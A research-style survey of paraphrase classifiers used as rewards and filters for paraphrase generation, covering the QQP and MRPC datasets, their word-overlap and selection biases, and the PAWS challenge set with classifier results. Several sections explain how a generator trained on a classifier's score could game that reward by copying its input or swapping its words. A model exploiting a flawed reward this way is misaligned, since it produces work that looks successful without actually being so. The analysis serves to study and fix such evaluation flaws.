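# Paraphrase classifiers as rewards for paraphrase generation, and the word-overlap shortcut

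## Paraphrase classifiers and how they score generated text

Paraphrase generation is the task of rewriting a sentence in other words without changing its meaning. Its uses include rewording search queries, matching a question to a document that phrases things differently, and producing extra training data for dialogue systems. To train a program that does this rewriting, called a generator, or to choose among its outputs, researchers need a score that separates good rewrites from bad ones. Since 2017, many have used a paraphrase classifier, a model trained on human-labelled sentence pairs to score whether two sentences are paraphrases.

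Many of these classifiers rely on shared words, so two sentences with the same vocabulary tend to score high even if they differ in meaning. This reliance is the overlap shortcut. A generator might exploit it to score well without paraphrasing, either by returning its input unchanged or by reordering the input's words so that they mean something else. Evidence about whether classifiers have this weakness doesn't settle whether generators trained on them have come to exploit it, or vice versa.

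### What counts as a paraphrase

*A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis, 2009) defines paraphrases as expressions that convey the same, or almost the same, information. Most people would accept "Wonderworks Ltd. is the constructor of the new bridge" as a paraphrase of "Wonderworks Ltd. constructed the new bridge", even though their meanings differ slightly, since the bridge in the first sentence may still be unfinished.

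A stricter definition uses entailment, where one sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the logical forms of two sentences, and B is the background knowledge that all speakers share, then the sentences are paraphrases if and only if φ₁ and B together entail φ₂, and φ₂ and B together entail φ₁. For example, given the background rule that whatever a person painted is that person's work, "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" entails "Mona Lisa is the work of Leonardo da Vinci". The second sentence does not entail the first, because a work need not be a painting, so the two are not paraphrases under this definition. Questions are neither true nor false, so Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis put a placeholder in the logical form for the unknown being asked about, and then apply the same two-way test.

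Datasets seldom hold to strict equivalence. Sancheti, Srinivasan and Rudinger (2022) note in *Entailment Relation Aware Paraphrase Generation* that approximate equivalence allows more varied rewordings but gives less control over what information a rewrite adds or drops.

Most of the classifiers at issue rely on the loosest standard in wide use, which comes from the question-and-answer website Quora. In 2017, Quora released about 400,000 labelled question pairs, a dataset now usually called Quora Question Pairs (QQP). The company wants a single page for each distinct question, so it counts two questions as duplicates if the intent behind them is identical, as with "What is the most populous state in the USA?" and a differently worded question about which American state has the most people. In its announcement, Quora treats identical intent and equivalent meaning as the same. Klemen and Robnik-Šikonja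 (2021), in *Extracting and filtering paraphrases by bridging natural language inference and paraphrasing*, show that questions with the same intent can differ in meaning. "How do I learn SQL?" and "Which is the best book for SQL?" both express a wish to learn the database language SQL, but a link to a video course would answer only the first.

Quora's standard for duplicate questions is hard to state. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) gave crowdworkers short instructions and 20 practice examples, then took the majority vote of five workers on each of up to 500 QQP test pairs. The votes matched Quora's labels 80.4% of the time, while BERT, a pretrained language model that had seen the full training set of 364,000 pairs, matched them 89.3% of the time. Nangia and Bowman found it difficult to write concise instructions that fitted the labels. On pairs where all five workers agreed,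 the gap shrank to about three points (89.4% for the workers and 92.5% for BERT), which suggests that unclear guidelines caused part of it. A high score from a classifier trained on QQP therefore means that Quora would probably have marked the pair as a duplicate, so some changes in meaning count as success even if the classifier uses no shortcut.

### Four outputs for one input

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), which introduced a dataset of sentence pairs that share much of their vocabulary, compares the phrase "Flights from New York to Florida" with one true paraphrase and one false one. A scoring method has to distinguish four possible outputs for this input: the true paraphrase, the false one, a copy and a trivial edit.

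| Output | Kind | Keeps the meaning? | Changes the wording? | Word-count similarity to the input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flights to Florida from NYC | good paraphrase | yes | yes | 0.73 |
| Flights from New York to Florida | copy | yes | no | 1.00 |
| Flights from New York City to Florida | trivial edit | yes | barely | 0.93 |
| Flights from Florida to New York | meaning-changing swap | no | only the order | 1.00 |

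The last column gives the cosine between the two sentences' bags of words, which are lists of word counts that ignore word order. A value of 1 means that both sentences contain the same words the same number of times. This is one way to measure lexical overlap, the degree to which two sentences use the same words. The good paraphrase scores lowest in this column, and the copy and the swap have the same score.

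*On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) identifies semantic similarity and lexical divergence as the two requirements of a paraphrase. Copying, which here includes trivial edits that leave the input almost unchanged, preserves the meaning but lacks lexical divergence. A meaning-changing swap reuses the input's words in an order that alters the sense, so it lacks semantic similarity.

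Shen and colleagues found that human raters marked down rewrites that hardly changed the input's wording, but past a certain point didn't reward further change. In their example, the input is "NLP is a potential research field". Raters gave 0.4 to "NLP is a promising research field", which changes one word. They gave 1.0 to both "NLP is a promising study area" and "The NLP field has high potential", although the second departs much further from the input. The same pattern held in a larger comparison, which used pairs of rewrites that were about equally close in meaning to the input but differed in their edit distance from it, on a scale from 0 to 1. When at least one rewrite in the pair was within 0.35 of the input, raters preferred the more reworded one, with a correlation of 0.64 on English tweets and 0.66 on Chinese banking questions. When both were further away than that, the correlation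 was about 0.02. The near-input groups were small (192 and 290 pairs), but the result is intuitive.

### Scoring by overlap with a reference

The older way to score a generated paraphrase is to compare it with a reference, a paraphrase of the same input that a person wrote. Three metrics dominate, all of them from other tasks such as machine translation and summarisation:

- BLEU is the share of the output's words and short word sequences that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for outputs that are too short.
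- ROUGE counts how much of the reference turns up in the output; its variant ROUGE-L looks for the longest run of words in the same order, with gaps allowed.
- METEOR matches single words, and also accepts matches by stem or synonym.

All three measure overlap with the reference, so they penalise a correct paraphrase that uses different words from the reference. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2017) made this complaint in *Paraphrase Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which describes the first system considered here to train its generator on a classifier's score. Their example is the input "how far is Earth from Sun". The output "what is the distance between Sun and Earth" is correct. But if the reference is "how many miles is it from Earth to Sun", the output contains only three of the reference's nine words, and no two neighbouring words of the output are neighbours in the reference,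 so ROUGE is very low. The unchanged input contains five of those nine words, so a generator trained to raise single-word ROUGE would do better here by copying it.

Human ratings support this complaint. On English tweets, Shen and colleagues found a correlation with raters' scores of −0.12 for BLEU, 0.27 for single-word ROUGE and 0.42 for METEOR. BERTScore, which can credit synonyms because it compares the vectors that a language model computes for the words, reached 0.47, which is better but still not good. BERTScore and similar metrics also still give a very high score to an exact copy of the input when they compare the output directly with the input. Among lightly reworded candidates, raters preferred those that had changed more, but BERTScore tended to score them lower, with a correlation of −0.42.

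### How a classifier turns two sentences into a score

Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis separate recognising paraphrases from generating them. Recognition, which more recent work calls paraphrase identification, takes a pair of sentences and returns a judgement, possibly a probability. Generation takes one sentence and returns new ones. A paraphrase classifier is a model for identification, and researchers test it on pairs from an existing dataset. When it is used to score a generator's text, it has to evaluate sentences that nobody has labelled.

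The classifier of Li and colleagues first represents every word as a vector. For each word in one sentence, it then forms a weighted average of the words in the other sentence, with most weight on the best matches, and passes the word and this average through a small network. It adds up the results over each sentence, and a final network turns the two sums into a score. Because the sums don't depend on word order, a model with only these parts would score "Flights from Florida to New York" as a paraphrase of "Flights from New York to Florida" exactly as high as a copy. Li and colleagues therefore add a code for each word's position to its vector. Models such as BERT read both sentences together and also receive word positions. Both designs give the classifier information about word order, but training may not teach it to use that information.

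Training sets the size of the final number. Write M(X, Y) for the score of sentence X with sentence Y, and Y⁻ for a sentence that is not a paraphrase of X. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

−log M(X, Y) − log(1 − M(X, Y⁻))

A true paraphrase that scores 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one that scores 0.1 adds 2.3. For non-paraphrases, higher scores add more to the loss, so training pushes the scores of labelled paraphrases towards 1 and the rest towards 0. The usual training data are QQP or the much smaller Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), which has 5,801 sentence pairs from news. The loss doesn't measure meaning directly, so the classifier can lower it by using any feature of a pair that predicts the label, including shared vocabulary.

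### The score as a reward and as a filter

A reward is a number that a generator is trained to make as large as possible. Li and colleagues set it equal to the classifier's score for the input X and the generated sentence Ŷ:

R = M(X, Ŷ)

The generator writes one word at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the input and on the words so far. It first learns in the ordinary way, by imitating reference paraphrases. Then reinforcement learning takes over. The generator samples a complete output, the classifier scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters in the direction

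R × Σₜ ∇ log p(ŷₜ | ŷ₁ … ŷₜ₋₁, X)

p is the probability the generator gave its t-th word, and ∇ log p is the change in parameters that would make that word more likely. Multiplying by R makes this change larger for outputs that scored well. Researchers often subtract a baseline from R, such as the average of recent rewards. If that average is 0.6, an output that scores 0.9 becomes more probable and one that scores 0.2 becomes less probable.

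This procedure (REINFORCE, in its basic form) needs only the score. Sancheti and colleagues stress that nobody has to differentiate the score with respect to the generator's parameters, so almost any scorer will work. This stage doesn't need a reference either. Li and colleagues point out that once the classifier exists, the generator can keep training on unpaired sentences, which are far easier to find than paraphrase pairs. But the generator gets no information beyond the score, so if a swap scores 0.95, the update makes swaps more likely, just as it would for a genuine paraphrase with that score.

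A filter keeps the generated candidates that score above a threshold and does not change the generator. Klemen and Robnik-Šikonja show the effect of the threshold, though on human-written sentences rather than generated ones. They took pairs in which one sentence was known to entail the other and used an entailment classifier to score the opposite direction. Keeping every pair for which entailment was the most likely label gave 16,300 pairs, and 79% of the 100 they checked by hand were exact paraphrases. A threshold of 0.90 gave 4,539 pairs, and 92% of a sample were exact paraphrases. A stricter threshold gives fewer but better pairs, provided the score reflects meaning. Hegde and Patil (2020), in *Unsupervised Paraphrase Generation using Pre-trained Language Models*, filtered generated candidates by a high threshold on vector similarity but still asked people to check the results, because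 the threshold did not guarantee correctness.

In either use, the classifier scores whether two sentences mean the same thing. Every sentence entails itself, so even a flawless classifier should give "Flights from New York to Florida" the top score when it is paired with itself. When a generator scores well by copying its input, the problem is that a test of meaning is being used as the whole measure of a paraphrase, not that the classifier is wrong. The classifier can be wrong about the pair with the swapped cities, though. Swapping them changes the meaning, so a high score is an error, and whether a classifier makes it depends on what it learned about word order from its training pairs.

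## Corpus evidence: how shared words predict the label

Two sentences picked at random almost never mean the same thing, so dataset builders who want a useful number of paraphrases must first look for promising candidate pairs, which tend to share words. The method of choosing candidates for MRPC and QQP determined how often high overlap occurs with the label "paraphrase" in a classifier's training data, and how often there are exceptions.

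### How Microsoft chose the MRPC pairs

Dolan and Brockett (2005), in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, started from news articles grouped by story. Loose rules about edit distance, sentence length and position in the article gave them 13.1 million candidate pairs. They kept pairs from articles whose author and copyright holder they could identify, and then applied four more conditions:

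- each sentence has between 5 and 40 words;
- the two sentences share at least three words;
- the shorter is at least two thirds as long as the longer;
- the two differ by at least eight edits.

This left 49,375 pairs. A support vector machine, a type of trained classifier, picked out 20,574 of them as likely paraphrases, and Dolan and Brockett drew 5,801 of those at random for human judges. Two judges rated each pair and a third settled disagreements. The judges accepted 3,900 pairs (67%) as equivalent in meaning.

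The eight-edit rule matters most here. Dolan and Brockett meant it to remove pairs that differed only in a typing error, a British spelling or an editor's small change. They turned each sentence into an alphabetical list of its distinct words, then counted the insertions and deletions needed to turn one list into the other. Alphabetical lists lose word order, so "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" are zero edits apart, and the rule discards the pair. A footnote in the same paper describes the rule differently, as an edit distance between the sentences as written. By that measure the pair is four edits apart, which is still too close. Whichever description is right, MRPC should contain no exact copies and almost no pairs in which swapping words changes the meaning.

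MRPC contains many non-paraphrases with a lot of shared vocabulary. Dolan and Brockett set the support vector machine to accept doubtful pairs because they wanted near misses among the negatives. The machine also seems to have relied on surface similarity. In a companion paper, *Support Vector Machines for Paraphrase Identification and Corpus Construction* (2005), Brockett and Dolan removed its synonym and word-form features one class at a time, and the results hardly changed. They took this as a sign that features such as edit distance still accounted for much of its performance. Word overlap in MRPC is therefore high for both labels. Dolan and Brockett cite a mean of 0.7 and concede that the three-shared-words rule excludes all paraphrases that share no words. They thought the corpus might be unsuitable for training classifiers and expected it to be useful mainly for testing them.

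### How Quora chose the QQP pairs

Quora published much less about its method. In its announcement, the company doesn't explain how it drew its first sample, which had many more duplicates than non-duplicates. It then added non-duplicates, including pairs of "related questions" on similar topics but with different meanings. It mentions no minimum overlap or edit distance, but warns that the questions are not representative of those people ask on the site.

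Sharma, Graesser and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset*, counted 149,263 duplicates (36.9%) and 255,027 non-duplicates (63.1%) among the 404,290 pairs in the release. Since duplicates outnumbered non-duplicates in the first sample, Quora probably added more than 100,000 of the non-duplicates in the second step. Much of what a classifier learns about non-paraphrases from QQP would then come from pairs that Quora added to balance the labels.

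### Pairs with exactly the same words

In the PAWS paper, Zhang and colleagues found about 1,000 QQP pairs in which both questions have the same bag of words. Only 20% of these were non-paraphrases, so a classifier that assumes questions with the same words are paraphrases would be wrong on about 200 such pairs in the whole dataset.

These 200 pairs are 0.05% of the 404,290 in QQP, so a classifier that gets all of them wrong and every other pair right still scores 99.95%. A test set of 10,000 pairs would contain about five such pairs. At 90% accuracy, the sampling error on a test set that size is about 0.3 points, so comparing two classifiers' accuracy on QQP would not reveal that one of them had learned to handle these cases.

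The assumption is useful because the other 800 pairs are duplicates. Among same-word pairs, 80% are duplicates, compared with 37% of all pairs. Finding that two questions have the same words therefore multiplies the odds of a duplicate by nearly seven, from about 0.6 to 1 up to 4 to 1. A classifier that can't read word order at all minimises its training loss on the same-word pairs by scoring each of them 0.8. Its loss is then about 0.5 per pair, which adds only 0.0012 to the average loss over the full dataset. Learning to tell the 200 non-duplicates from the 800 duplicates could therefore reduce the average loss by at most that amount.

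These figures show that a classifier can ignore word order on QQP and lose almost no accuracy, but not that any classifier does ignore it. A pretrained model such as BERT has already been trained on a great deal of text before it is trained on Quora questions, and may already be sensitive to order. Attention to order might also improve accuracy on some of the QQP pairs that share most but not all of their words. Zhang and colleagues repeat the 80% figure for pairs with "high" overlap and different word order, but they give no threshold and no separate count, so the size of this larger group is unclear.

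### Does QQP have many similar-looking non-duplicates?

Two papers describe the same release of QQP in nearly opposite terms. Li and colleagues write that it has many good non-paraphrases that are "literally similar but semantically different", though they give no count. They suggest that training on these made their classifier better at identifying paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues write that few of QQP's negatives have high word overlap.

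They do give the example of "are analogue clocks better than digital" and "is analogue better than digital". The first question has six words, the second has five, and they share four, so the cosine between their bags of words is 4/√30, or 0.73. The cosine is the same for "Flights from New York to Florida" and its good paraphrase "Flights to Florida from NYC". It is well below 0.9, the minimum Zhang and colleagues set when they later collected their own high-overlap paraphrases.

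The four shared words also come in the same order in both questions. The missing noun changes the meaning, because without "clocks" the second question could be about sound recording or photography. A classifier can learn from this pair that a missing noun matters, using word counts alone, but it would not learn that swapping two cities matters.

The two descriptions are compatible if "similar" means something different in each. QQP may well have thousands of negatives like the analogue clocks example, where most of the words match but an important one doesn't. It has about 200 where all the words match. The first group is useful for training the evaluator if the generator drops or replaces a word. Only pairs like the second group help if the generator reorders its input, and in that case Zhang and colleagues have the stronger argument. The 87% accuracy that Li and colleagues report for their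 classifier on Quora data isn't evidence against that argument, because it would be practically the same if the classifier failed on every same-word pair.

### How far word counts go

Exact matches are a tiny part of QQP, so they are weak evidence of how well overlap predicts the label in general. Sharma and colleagues measured this by adding hand-made features in steps to three decision-tree-based classifiers and averaging the results. Always answering "not a duplicate" gives an accuracy of 63.1%. Using the lengths of the two questions raised this only to 63.7%. Adding the number of words in common brought it to 68.5%, and adding a second count that left out function words such as "the" brought it to 70.7%. With all 25 features, which included shared prefixes and whether the last words matched, accuracy was 74.6%. The two counts of shared words supplied 7 of the 11.5 points gained over always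 answering "not a duplicate".

They also trained neural networks on the words themselves. The best was a continuous bag-of-words model, which combines the vectors of a question's words without regard to their order. It reached 83.4%, while four versions of an LSTM, a network that reads the words in sequence, got between 81.4% and 82.3%. Ansari and Sharma (2020), in *Identifying Semantically Duplicate Questions Using Data Science Approach*, list results from an earlier study of QQP in which the ranking was reversed, with an LSTM at 83.2% and a bag-of-words network at 77.3%. The reversal suggests that details of design and training matter as much as access to word order. Still, a network that ignores word order can classify more than 80% of QQP correctly.

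One of the simpler models in Sharma and colleagues' comparison is a logistic regression that gives a weight to each word in the first question and a separate weight to each word in the second, and adds the weights. The word "clocks" in one question contributes the same amount whether or not the other question also contains it, so the model cannot detect overlap. It still reached 75.4%, slightly more than the trees that used overlap features. The label must therefore be partly predictable without comparing the two questions.

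### Leaks from the choice of pairs

QQP uses many of its questions more than once. Of 537,933 distinct questions, 111,780 occur in more than one pair, and one occurs 158 times. Sharma and colleagues mostly split the data at random, so a question could appear in both training and test pairs. When they prevented this, the validation accuracy of a support vector machine using sequences of up to three words fell from 78.8% to 65.9%. That is less than three points above the accuracy of always answering "not a duplicate".

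Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), a different group from the one behind PAWS, went further in *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets* and left out the text altogether. They replaced each question with an identifier and computed three numbers for every pair: how many times the first question occurs in the dataset, how many times the second does, and how many other questions are paired with both. They trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, to predict the label from these numbers. For comparison, they trained another on 15 surface features of the text, namely word overlap in several forms, BLEU between the two sentences, and the difference in length. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the LSTM figures taken from earlier papers. The QQP test set has equal numbers of duplicates and non-duplicates.

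| What the classifier uses | QQP | MRPC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (always the commonest label) | 50.0 | 66.5 |
| Overlap, BLEU and length | 68.2 | 73.9 |
| Which sentences were paired, without their text | 79.6 | 66.7 |
| The words, read by an LSTM | 82.6 | 70.6 |

On MRPC, how the sentences are paired doesn't help predict the label, and surface features do better than a neural network that takes the words as input. On QQP, surface features are clearly useful but still give the wrong label for almost a third of the pairs, so overlap is far from a complete guide to the label. This fits Li and colleagues' impression that many non-duplicates look similar, although duplicates with few words in common would cause errors too. How the questions are paired predicts the label much better than overlap does, since the number of questions paired with both members of a pair was enough by itself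 to reach 79.7% accuracy.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues found that two questions that both occur often in the Quora dataset are usually duplicates, while a frequent question and a rare one usually are not. They suspect that the non-duplicates Quora added caused this pattern. A "related question" brought in to make one negative pair would occur once or twice, while questions from the original sample would occur more often. This explanation remains a guess because Quora never published the details.

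A classifier that receives only two sentences can't look up how often each occurs in QQP. To test whether it learns the pattern anyway, Zhang, Bai and colleagues trained an LSTM on QQP in the ordinary way and then paired each of 517,970 training questions with itself. Every such pair is a duplicate with complete overlap, so a classifier that relied on overlap alone would accept them all. Averaged over ten training runs, the LSTM accepted 89.5% of the pairs and rejected the other 55,000 or so. It gave lower scores to questions that occur only once in the dataset. Overlap is the same for all these pairs, so the difference must come from the questions, which the network either memorised or recognised by their wording. If such a network served as an evaluator, it would mark down some copies for a reason unrelated to whether copying is good paraphrasing.

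To correct for this, they gave each training pair a weight, ranging from 0.51 to almost 5,000. Pairs whose label the three numbers predict correctly count for less, and pairs whose label they predict wrongly count for more. This method assumes that, outside the dataset, how often a question occurs is unrelated to whether a pair is a duplicate, which they consider reasonable but can't verify. The network trained with these weights accepted 92.6% of the identical pairs. Its accuracy on the ordinary QQP test set fell from 84.0% to 82.9%, which is expected if part of the original score came from the leak. On MRPC, which neither network had trained on, accuracy rose from 51.9% to 56.8%. Calling every MRPC pair a paraphrase would have scored 67%, so the leak explains only part of why a classifier trained on Quora questions does poorly on news sentences.

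## Challenge-set evidence: PAWS and its scrambled sentences

Non-duplicates in which both questions use the same words can show whether trained classifiers ignore word order, but QQP has too few of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore made thousands of new pairs of this kind. Their dataset, PAWS, is a challenge set, meaning test data built around cases where a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. Its two main parts are PAWS-QQP, with 12,665 pairs made from Quora questions, and PAWS-Wiki, with 65,401 pairs made from Wikipedia sentences.

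### Generating fluent swaps

Shuffling words at random mostly produces gibberish, which a classifier might reject for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues wanted swaps that read like ordinary sentences. A tagger labels each word of a source sentence with its part of speech, and another program identifies the names of people, places and organisations. If it identifies a name with a probability above 95%, the label for that kind of name replaces the part of speech. The sequence of labels becomes a template with a slot for each word or name. In "Flights from New York to Florida", two slots are for locations, and either New York or Florida can fill each one.

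A beam search then fills the slots from left to right. At each slot, it extends the partial sentences with every candidate of the right type and keeps the 100 results with the highest probability under a language model. The search can use each word only once, so a finished sentence has the same bag of words as its source.

Write s for the source, s′ for the most probable other sentence that the search finds, and p for the language model's probability. Zhang and colleagues kept the pair if

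log p(s′) ≥ log p(s) − 3

If the logarithm is natural, s′ can be at most about 20 (e³) times less probable than s. They set the threshold of 3 by hand to balance sentence quality against the number of pairs. They also removed 99% of the pairs that only reorder a list, such as "A and B" and "B and A". About 3% of the candidates passed all the filters, which left 16,280 pairs from Quora and 50,000 from Wikipedia.

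The template restricts which words can swap places. Two adjectives can, as in "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?", but an adjective and a noun can't.

### Adding paraphrases by back-translation

Swapping words usually changes the meaning. Human raters judged 67% of the Quora swaps and 88% of the Wikipedia swaps to be non-paraphrases. On a test made only of swapped pairs, a classifier could do well by rejecting every pair with high word overlap, so Zhang and colleagues also needed paraphrases with high overlap.

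The PAWS researchers produced these rewrites by back-translation, translating a sentence into another language and then back again. They chose German because it led to more reordering than other languages. They took the five best German translations of each sentence and the five best English translations of each of those, which gave up to 25 rewrites. They kept a rewrite only if the cosine between its word counts and the original's was at least 0.9. This limit allows some changes of wording, such as "founded the rock band" for "formed the rock band", whereas swapped sentences have a cosine of exactly 1 before any human editing.

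They also measured how much the word order had changed. To compute the inversion rate, they linked each word in one sentence to the same word in the other, then calculated the fraction of all pairs of links that cross. In their worked example, six words match, which gives 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs of links. Nine of these cross, so the inversion rate is 9/15, or 0.6.

The measure does not capture whether reordering changes the meaning. In the flights example, the true paraphrase reorders the words more than the false one does. Between "Flights from New York to Florida" and the false paraphrase, "Flights from Florida to New York", 5 of the 15 pairs of links cross, a rate of 0.33. *Releasing PAWS and PAWS-X* (Zhang and Yang, 2019), Google's announcement of the data, gives "Flights to Florida from New York" as a true paraphrase of the original, and for that pair of sentences 6 of the 15 cross, a rate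 of 0.4.

Zhang and colleagues sampled the back-translations so that at least half had an inversion rate above 0.02. This is a low threshold, because a 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of links and needs only four crossings to exceed it.

PAWS used back-translation only for Wikipedia sentences, because the translation models did poorly on Quora questions. The paraphrases in PAWS-QQP therefore come from word swaps that happened to preserve the meaning.

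### Human checks and balanced labels

Annotators first read each swapped sentence without its source and accepted, corrected or rejected it. Of the 16,280 Quora sentences, they accepted 10,699, corrected 3,626 and rejected 1,955. Most corrections were small, such as changing "a apple" to "an apple", but because of them, some final pairs no longer have exactly the same words.

Five raters then judged whether each remaining pair was a paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues used a pair in their experiments only if at least four raters agreed, which removed pairs such as "Why is the 20th-century music so different from the 21st music?" and the same question with the centuries swapped. That left 12,665 of 14,325 Quora pairs. On these, a single rater's answer matched the majority 95.8% of the time. This figure is slightly inflated because each answer also counts towards the majority, but people clearly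 find the task easy.

For Wikipedia, a final step combined existing pairs into new ones and labeled them by rule. Suppose s₁ is a source sentence, s₂ its swapped version and s₁′ its back-translation. If s₁ is a paraphrase of both s₂ and s₁′, then s₂ and s₁′ are labeled as paraphrases of each other. If s₁ is a paraphrase of only one of them, they are labeled as non-paraphrases. If it is a paraphrase of neither, they get no label, since two sentences can both differ in meaning from a third and still mean the same thing. By subtraction, about 25,000 of the PAWS-Wiki pairs got their labels from these rules rather than from raters. The rules would be exact if paraphrases were strictly equivalent in meaning, but raters allow small differences, which can add up, so a few of these labels may be wrong.

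Without combined pairs, nearly all non-paraphrases would be swaps and nearly all paraphrases would be back-translations, so a classifier could learn to recognise how a pair was made instead of comparing meanings. Combining pairs adds non-paraphrases in which one sentence is a back-translation.

### Six classifiers on PAWS-QQP

Zhang and colleagues trained six models on QQP, tested them on QQP and PAWS-QQP, and then trained them again with the PAWS-QQP training pairs added. The models differ in how they handle word order:

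- BOW compares the two sentences' words and two-word sequences, and so has only very local information about order.
- BiLSTM reads each sentence in both directions and compares the two resulting vectors.
- ESIM also reads each sentence in both directions, but passes the vectors through further layers before deciding.
- DecAtt matches words across the two sentences without using their order, much like the classifier of Li and colleagues without its position codes.
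- DIIN compares short word sequences across the two sentences, using a network of a type common in image recognition.
- BERT reads both sentences together after pretraining on more than three billion words.

PAWS-QQP has 11,988 training pairs and 677 development pairs but no test set, so the results are for the development pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC). A threshold on the classifier's score divides the pairs into accepted and rejected. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that are paraphrases, and recall is the share of all paraphrases that the classifier accepts. The AUC averages precision as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random ranking scores roughly the percentage of paraphrases in the data.

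| Model | QQP accuracy | PAWS-QQP accuracy, trained on QQP | AUC | PAWS-QQP accuracy, trained on both | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BOW | 83.2 | 29.0 | 27.1 | 30.0 | 27.3 |
| BiLSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 37.9 | 57.6 | 52.3 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 26.9 | 66.5 | 48.1 |
| DecAtt | 87.8 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 67.4 | 51.1 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 32.4 | 83.8 | 77.8 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 35.1 | 85.0 | 83.1 |
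| Always "yes" | 50 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Always "no" | 50 | 72 | 28 | 72 | 28 |

(Zhang and Yang's announcement gives BERT's accuracy after retraining as 83.1%, which is actually its AUC.)

The last two rows depend on how many of the 677 pairs are paraphrases. In the notes to the released data, Zhang and colleagues give a single figure of 31.3% for all of PAWS-QQP. On that figure, always answering "yes" would score 31% and always answering "no" 69%. The share in the development set turns out to be somewhat lower, and two later papers make it possible to work it out. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, trained BERT on QQP and reported its accuracy on PAWS-QQP separately for paraphrases (96.9%) and non-paraphrases (9.8%). Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, combined these into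 an overall accuracy of 34.3% on the 677 pairs. If x is the share of paraphrases, then

96.9x + 9.8(1 − x) = 34.3

which gives x = 0.28, or about 190 pairs. The figures for another of Utama and colleagues' models give the same answer.

An accuracy of 33.5% is in a sense worse than guessing, but it is what a classifier gets if it labels nearly every pair a paraphrase. It doesn't mean that BERT has the labels backwards. BERT scores about five points above a classifier that labels every pair a paraphrase, and BOW scores one point above it. The separate rates for each class make this clearer. Utama and colleagues' BERT wrongly accepted 90.2% of the non-paraphrases, or roughly 440 of 487.

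For most of the models, the AUC rules out a stricter threshold as a fix, since that would work only if true paraphrases scored higher than swaps, say 0.95 against 0.8. After training on QQP alone, BOW, ESIM and DecAtt rank the pairs no better than random scores would. BERT and BiLSTM do slightly better, with AUCs of 35.1 and 37.9 against 28 for random scores, but no threshold would turn either into a useful test of word order. ESIM has the highest accuracy of the six models but an AUC of only 26.9, so it seems to reject more pairs than the others without picking out the right ones. AUC matters more than accuracy for a reward, because the generator's reward is the score itself.

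Later runs found similarly low accuracy for BERT trained on QQP. On the 677 pairs, Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues got 34.5%, and Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, got 36.1% after training for longer. Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Debiasing Masks*, report 44.3%, the highest of these, but their BERT still classified 77% of the non-paraphrases as paraphrases. Differences of a few points at this level are weak evidence of how well a model understands word order. When Tu and colleagues trained BERT on QQP without pretraining, it scored 40.6%, more than their pretrained version, although its accuracy on QQP was almost eight points lower.

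BERT does have some sensitivity to word order, however. Zhang and colleagues list five PAWS pairs with high overlap, four of them non-paraphrases. BERT trained on QQP wrongly accepted a pair that swaps bad people becoming good with good people becoming bad, but it correctly rejected one about the cheapest flights between South America and Europe. BOW accepted all five pairs.

### Retraining with PAWS-QQP pairs

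The models may score poorly because they can't represent the difference between a sentence and its swapped version, or because training on QQP did little to teach it. Adding the 11,988 PAWS-QQP training pairs helps separate these explanations. BERT's accuracy rose from 33.5% to 85.0% and DIIN's from 32.8% to 83.8%, while BOW's rose by one point. Missing data was most of the problem for BERT and DIIN, but BOW could not have learned much from any number of such pairs.

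The gains also need to be compared with a trivial baseline. Always answering "no" scores 72% on the development set, so BERT's 85.0% removes slightly less than half of that baseline's errors. This is a real improvement, but much smaller than the rise from 33.5% suggests. DecAtt gains 34 points but reaches only 67.4%, and it, ESIM and BiLSTM all still score below the baseline. Accuracy alone might suggest that these three models learned only to answer "no" more often.

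Their AUCs show that they learned slightly more than that. DecAtt's AUC rose from 26.3 to 51.1, well above 28. Since DecAtt doesn't use word order, it must have used clues in the words themselves. Human corrections changed the vocabulary of some pairs, and certain words may be more common in swaps that preserve the meaning. Zhang and colleagues don't investigate which clues it used, but they would be of little help if a generator swapped words in other kinds of sentences.

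Retraining did not lower BERT's accuracy on ordinary questions, which was 90.5% on QQP both before and after. Yet the original and retrained classifiers differed by more than 50 points on swaps, which confirms by experiment what the count of same-word pairs implied.

Both BERT and DIIN needed thousands of examples, so the 200 or so same-word non-duplicates in QQP were unlikely to be enough. With 6,000 PAWS-QQP pairs, their AUCs had risen from about 30 to 74, and they were still rising at the full 11,988. Utama and colleagues added fewer pairs to QQP and kept about 10,000 PAWS-QQP pairs for testing. With 2,500 added pairs, BERT reached 71.6% accuracy, barely above the roughly 69% it would get by always answering "no". As they added pairs, BERT got better at rejecting non-paraphrases but slowly got worse at accepting paraphrases. Tu and colleagues found that it was hard to reach 90% even when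 they trained directly on PAWS-QQP, and that accuracy fell as the sentences got longer.

### Why identical pairs stayed in the training data

When annotators corrected a swapped sentence, they sometimes turned it back into its source, producing a pair of identical sentences. Zhang and colleagues removed such pairs from the development and test sets but kept them for training, where they make up about 8% of the corpus. They explain in a footnote that a model trained without these pairs would give low scores to identical sentences.

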